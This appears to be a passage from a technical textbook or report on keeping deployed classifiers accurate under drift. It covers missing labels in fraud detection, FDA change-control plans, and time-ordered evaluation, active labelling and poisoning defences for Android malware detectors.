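A fraud classifier affects which labels the bank receives, because a blocked payment never leads to a dispute. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the classifier blocks 80 payments, 60 of them fraudulent and 20 legitimate. The bank later gets labels only for the 9,920 approved payments, which include the other 40 fraudulent ones.

If the bank retrains on the approved payments alone, the fraud rate appears to be 0.4% instead of 1%. The missing frauds are the ones the old classifier blocked, so the new classifier may learn that such payments are safe and start approving them. If the bank instead labels every blocked payment as fraud, it teaches the new classifier to repeat the 20 false alarms. The old classifier's precision would also appear to be 100% instead of 75%.

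Missing labels also distort comparisons between versions. The old classifier approved all 40 of the labelled frauds, so on this data it has caught none. A new version that flags 10 of them looks better, even if it would miss most of the 60 frauds that the old one blocked. Shadow running has the same gap, because payments that the old version blocks never get labels. It can eventually show whether the new version is right to block a payment that the old one approves, but not whether it is right to approve one that the old one blocks.

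The bank can fill the gap by investigating a random sample of blocked payments, for example by calling the cardholders. With a 10% sample, it would check about eight of the 80 and find about six frauds. Each checked payment gets a weight of 10, so the six frauds stand for the 60 that the classifier blocked. The same importance weighting corrects for an uneven sample when measuring accuracy. Calling cardholders takes staff time, but the bank would lose the stolen money if it instead let some suspicious payments through to learn which were fraudulent.

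The same problem arises when people act on a prediction and prevent the predicted outcome. If doctors treat patients whom a model identifies as at high risk of death and the treatment works, the next training set records those patients as survivors. A model retrained on these records without information about the treatment may rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors could then fail to treat them.

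### When updates need approval

In some fields, the operator needs outside approval to release a new version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including those that use AI, before they go on sale. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan to avoid filing a new marketing submission for each significant change to a device.

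The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing submission, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without further submissions. For a model that predicts hospital admissions, a plan might specify quarterly retraining on the latest two years of records, the accuracy each version must reach on held-out patients, and the groups of patients to test separately.

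In the cost model for retraining, where each retraining cost $500 and the staleness cost grew by $10 a day, the best interval was 10 days and the total cost was $100 a day. If every new version also needed a submission costing $49,500, the best interval would be 100 days and the total would be $1,000 a day. A plan that added $50,000 to the original submission would pay for itself in about 56 days. These amounts are invented. A real plan would still require validation of each version. Waiting for a decision also adds to the cost, as late labels do, because the new model ages in the meantime.

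The exemption covers only the changes in the plan. A manufacturer can plan for routine retraining on newer records, but drift may require a change that nobody foresaw, such as a new input or a different type of model. Other countries may adopt similar rules. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. The rules for generative AI are less settled. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking for views on how to evaluate generative-AI medical devices before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

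## Android malware detection as a long-running test

Android malware detection is one of the few applications in which researchers can test monitoring, labelling and retraining together over many years, because public archives keep large numbers of dated apps along with antivirus verdicts. A typical detector classifies an app without running it, using a list that records each possible feature as present or absent. The features are the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code.

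### Why malware drifts

Malware authors adapt to the detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they often submit early versions of their apps to public detection tools, presumably to see what gets caught. They can also do the same harm with code that has different features. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, describe an app that sends stolen data by text message and a later variant that sends it by encrypted web request. The variant doesn't need the text-message permission, so a detector trained to treat that permission as a sign of malware can't use it to identify the variant.

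New families of malware (groups of malicious apps that behave alike) also keep appearing, and harmless apps change as developers adopt new Android functions. A detector's performance can decay quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

### Testing in time order

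If researchers split ten years of apps at random, the detector trains on some apps from 2020 and faces others from 2016. It has then already seen later members of the families it is supposed to discover, and scores better than any operator could have managed in 2016. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, follow three rules against such errors, which come from a 2019 evaluation framework called TESSERACT:

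- All training apps must be older than the test apps.
- All apps in a test set must come from the same period. If the malware were from 2014 and the harmless apps from 2018, a detector could score well by recognising the year.
- The share of malware in the test must match the real share, which the researchers put at about 10%.

The third rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If half the test apps are malicious, 98% of its alerts are correct and its F1 is 0.94. If a tenth are malicious, only 83% of its alerts are correct and its F1 is 0.87.

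TESSERACT also introduced a summary score, the area under time (AUT). With P_k as the performance in month k, usually F1, and N months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (P_k + P_{k+1}) / 2

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs of months. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT, so an operator should look at the latest months as well.

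### LAMDA: detectors left without updates

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and about 37% of them are malicious. It labels an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did. It leaves out apps with one to three flags, which probably makes detection easier than it is for an operator.

They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees.

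| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three detectors ended with an F1 between 42% and 48%. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024.

Part of the fall in F1 comes from the falling proportion of malware among the apps. Malware makes up about half of the data for 2013 and 2014 but under 2% for 2024, and the data for 2025 contain only 23 malicious apps among more than 44,000. A detector with the error rates in the first row of the table would have an F1 below 4% on the 2025 apps. But the share of malware missed, which does not depend on this proportion, also rose from 2% to 64%.

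LAMDA differs from an operator's conditions in two other ways. Its 4,561 features are the ones that varied most across all years, which nobody could have known in 2014. Its labels were also assigned with hindsight, and some have changed since. When the researchers checked again, antivirus programs no longer flagged 2,985 of the apps labeled malicious, including 5% of those from 2017.

### One monthly round

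Most studies of detectors that do get updates simulate the same monthly routine:

1. The current detector scores the month's new apps, and the researchers record its accuracy.
2. A selection rule picks a fixed number of these apps, typically 50 to 400, for analysts to label.
3. The researchers add the labelled apps to the training data and retrain the detector.
4. The new version scores the next month's apps.

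The monthly schedule is a convention. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) reported that retraining only after a drift alarm could also maintain performance. *ActDroid* (2024) combined drift alarms with training only on low-confidence apps and used up to 76% fewer labels.

These simulations label a larger share of apps than analysts could in practice. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store, while an average company can review 80 a day by hand. At 10,000 apps a day, 400 labels a month would cover about 0.13% of submissions. In APIGraph, a common test set with apps from 2012 to 2018, 400 labels a month cover about 11% of the apps from the final year. The simulations also provide labels immediately, although antivirus companies can take weeks to agree on a new variant.

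Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared selection rules on Android apps, updating the model quarterly, and on Windows programs, updating it monthly. One rule, BADGE, calculates the gradient each input would produce if the model's own prediction were right, and favours inputs whose gradients are large and unlike one another. The table shows the average F1 of a random forest that wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs.

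| Share of new programs labelled | Random | Highest entropy | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 1% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 80.1% |
| Android, 10% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Windows, 1% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Windows, 10% | 86.5% | 90.4% | 90.3% |

Without retraining, F1 was 78.1% on Android and 66.3% on Windows. Retraining with every label raised it to 86.1% on Android and 91.4% on Windows. On Windows, 10% of the labels gave nearly the full benefit, and a random 1% gave about two fifths of it. Choosing which inputs to label by uncertainty did much worse than choosing at random at 1%, but better at 10%. A very small batch of uncertain inputs can be unrepresentative, which is one reason to mix in some random ones.

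A tenth of the Windows programs is still a lot to review. If the 1.5 million programs were spread evenly over two years, a tenth would be about 6,000 a month, while 80 reviews a day is about 2,400 a month. The Android figures are doubtful for a separate reason, because the paper describes training data that run to 2021 and test data that start in January 2020. Unless this is a misprint, the test breaks the first TESSERACT rule.

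### CITADEL: adding unlabelled apps

An operator could also let the detector label new apps itself and retrain it on its most confident labels. Minnei and colleagues found that, without any labels from analysts, this was worse than not retraining. On Windows, F1 fell from 66.3% to between 54.6% and 60.9%, depending on the settings, because the detector learned from its own mistakes. When analysts first labelled 1% or 2% of the new programs, adding a modest number of the detector's own labels helped.

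CITADEL combines the two sources of labels. For each unlabelled app, it flips about 1% of the features at random and runs the detector. If the detector is at least 95% confident, CITADEL keeps the prediction as a provisional label. It then flips about 5% of the app's original features and trains the detector to make the same prediction. When the flips remove a familiar sign of malware, the detector has to rely on the app's other features, which may include newer ones.

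To choose apps for the analysts, CITADEL adds three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − margin) + distance to the nearest labelled app + (1 − confidence)

With only two possible answers, the rescaled margin and confidence are identical, so the rule counts uncertainty twice and unfamiliarity once.

The table shows the average F1 with 400 labels a month. Chen-AL is the earlier method of Chen, Ding and Wagner. The last column uses a sample of LAMDA's apps with a different set of features.

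| Method | APIGraph | LAMDA | LAMDA sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITADEL's training, no monthly labels | 67.2% | 30.9% | 26.2% |
| The same, random choice | 79.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| The same, smallest margin | 92.3% | 75.7% | 42.7% |
| Full CITADEL | 93.5% | 77.7% | 44.9% |
| Chen-AL | 92.4% | 43.0% | 30.0% |

Selecting apps by margin alone gave most of the gain over random selection, and CITADEL's other components added between one and two points. On LAMDA, 50 labels a month gave an F1 of 70.9%, and increasing that to 400 a month added only seven points.

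Random choice did far worse here than in Minnei and colleagues' tests. The provisional labels may be one reason. If a random sample misses a new family, the detector may confidently label its members harmless and then train on those labels. A good selection rule therefore probably matters more to an operator who uses provisional labels than to one who trains only on analysts' labels.

CITADEL's 35-point lead over Chen-AL on LAMDA is weak evidence about their selection methods, because Chen-AL had stopped working as a detector. In 2024 it wrongly flagged 9,527 of 9,686 apps. An operator who tracked the share of apps flagged would have noticed and stepped in. On APIGraph, where Chen-AL worked well, CITADEL led by 1.1 points.

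The reduction in computing time is clearer. With 100,000 apps, one pass of initial training and one of retraining took CITADEL 96 seconds and Chen-AL 2,312 seconds, or 24 times as long. CITADEL also needed labels for only 40% of the apps from the first year. On APIGraph, reducing this share to 10% lowered F1 by about half a point.

More recent work further reduces the number of labels needed each month. *HYDRA* (2026) reports a median miss rate of 39% with 50 labels a month. DREAM, the method from *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), missed 41% with 400 a month. Analysts' time may fall by less than the number of labels, since some apps take much longer to analyse than others.

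### DRMD: classify, reject or ask for a label

A detector can also pass an app to an analyst instead of classifying it, which is called rejection. This prevents some mistakes immediately, and the analyst's answer can serve as a training label.

DRMD uses reinforcement learning to decide whether to classify each app as harmless, classify it as malicious or decline to classify it. McFadden and colleagues evaluated it on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and 159,839 from 2021 to 2023, using the first year of each set for training.

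The first experiments replaced the reject action with a simple monthly rule that picked the most uncertain apps for labelling, rejection or both. The table shows AUT in percent with the larger of two feature sets. The figures in brackets are DRMD's lead over the best of three other detectors that used the same rule.

| Labels a month | Rejections a month | Apps from 2014–2018 | Apps from 2021–2023 |
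|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.0 (+5.4) | 60.8 (−3.7) |
| 50 | 0 | 71.4 (+1.9) | 72.0 (+1.5) |
| 400 | 0 | 73.4 (−8.2) | 77.4 (+1.8) |
| 400 | 400 | 77.5 (+2.9) | 86.0 (+10.8) |

The first 50 labels a month raised AUT by 11 to 13 points, and the next 350 added only 2 to 5. DRMD's advantage was much less consistent. With 400 labels and no rejections, a conventional detector beat it by 8 points on the older apps. All the detectors selected apps for labeling by uncertainty, so the comparison does not show how well random selection would have worked.

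Rejection raises the score partly because the hard apps no longer count toward it. On the newer apps, 400 rejections a month raised AUT from 60.8 to 74.9 without retraining. An operator has to weigh this gain against the analysts' time and the delay for each rejected app. If the monthly rule picks the most uncertain apps both to reject and to label, the same 400 reviews might cover both.

When DRMD learned which apps to reject, the number of rejections was hard to control. In tests where the rejected apps were the only new training data, it rejected between 3 and 947 apps a month, depending on the data and the penalty for rejecting. When it rejected very few, it hardly adapted. McFadden and colleagues fixed this by adding or removing apps to reach a set number of labels. With 400 labels a month, the learned version scored 79.3 on the newer apps with about 47 rejections, while the simple rule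 scored 79.8 with 50. The simple rule also scored slightly higher on the older apps. The main advantage of learned rejection is that it works as soon as an app arrives, whereas the simple rule is applied only at the end of the month.

The published reward formula may explain why the learned version did no better. A correct answer earns about ten times as much for a malicious app as for a harmless one, and a wrong answer loses what a correct one would have earned. Suppose these amounts are 10 points and 1 point, and DRMD would otherwise call an app harmless. Rejecting the app earns 1 point if it is malicious and loses 10 if it is harmless. Calling it malicious earns 10 points if it is malicious and loses only 1 if it is harmless, so it is better than rejecting in both cases. The same is true for every app, so a network that maximised this reward would never reject anything. DRMD did reject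 apps, so either its code differs from the formula or its training did not reach the best policy.

### When attackers supply the training data

The monthly round has a security weakness because malware authors supply some of the apps the next detector learns from. This allows poisoning, which means submitting inputs to make a future version of the model worse, either in general or only on the attacker's own apps.

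A selection rule can increase an attacker's influence on the retraining data. Suppose 10,000 apps arrive in a month, 100 of them from an attacker, and analysts label 400. Random selection would pick about four of the attacker's apps. A rule that favours uncertain or unfamiliar apps might pick all 100, a quarter of the new labels, if the attacker had designed them to look that way.

Careful labelling reduces the risk but does not remove it, since even correctly labelled examples can shift what a model learns. Provisional labels are more exposed because no analyst checks them. Outside labels can also be unsafe. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) found that attackers can manipulate the crowd-sourced antivirus verdicts on which many detectors train. A separate drift detector gives some protection, since *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and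 Papernot, 2026) found that attacks that work on a malware classifier do not always work on the drift detector beside it.

Ordinary retraining can also repair some of the damage, as later labels outweigh the poisoned ones. In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues reported that one of their settings had a recovery rate of 70% and an average recovery time of nine months, which is long for a detector that needs monthly updates to stay useful. An earlier poster from the same project, *RPAL* (2023), found that heavier poisoning delayed recovery and that the best-performing detectors were not always the best at recovering.

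Tests with wrong labels give weaker evidence. When Haque and colleagues flipped 20% of CITADEL's labels at random, F1 on APIGraph fell from 93.5% to 87.8%, and with 90% flipped it was still 70%. A two-class detector should learn to give mostly wrong answers if 90% of its training labels are wrong, so the flips probably affected only some of the training data. An attacker would also choose the most damaging examples instead of random ones. Haque and colleagues suggest that combining several selection criteria makes CITADEL harder to manipulate, but they did not test it against an attacker.

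An operator can limit the damage by using part of the label budget for randomly chosen apps and by testing each new version of the model on apps that outsiders could not have planted. The test can only show whether detection has worsened for the kinds of app it includes, so it could miss an attack that affects one rare kind. The operator therefore also needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version.

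### What applies without an adversary

Testing in time order matters wherever data change, whatever the cause. A hospital that randomly split ten years of visits into training and test sets would overestimate the accuracy of its admission model, just as a malware researcher would with apps. Extra labels should also bring diminishing gains in other fields, because the first labels from a new period correct the most common new mistakes and later ones mostly cover the same mistakes. Training a model on its own confident answers is also risky whether or not there is an attacker.

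Malware detectors probably decay faster than models in fields such as medicine, where patients do not change their symptoms to mislead a triage model. The Western Australian admission model still ranked patients well after six years without updates. Selecting samples by uncertainty beat random choice by a large margin in CITADEL's tests, but the margin is probably smaller elsewhere. In the earlier comparison of 14 selection rules, the best one beat random choice by only half a percentage point.

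A bank is closer to the malware case, since thieves test its defences and make some of the payments it handles. But malware analysts can examine an app as soon as it arrives, while the bank has to wait for disputes or pay investigators to learn which payments were fraudulent.
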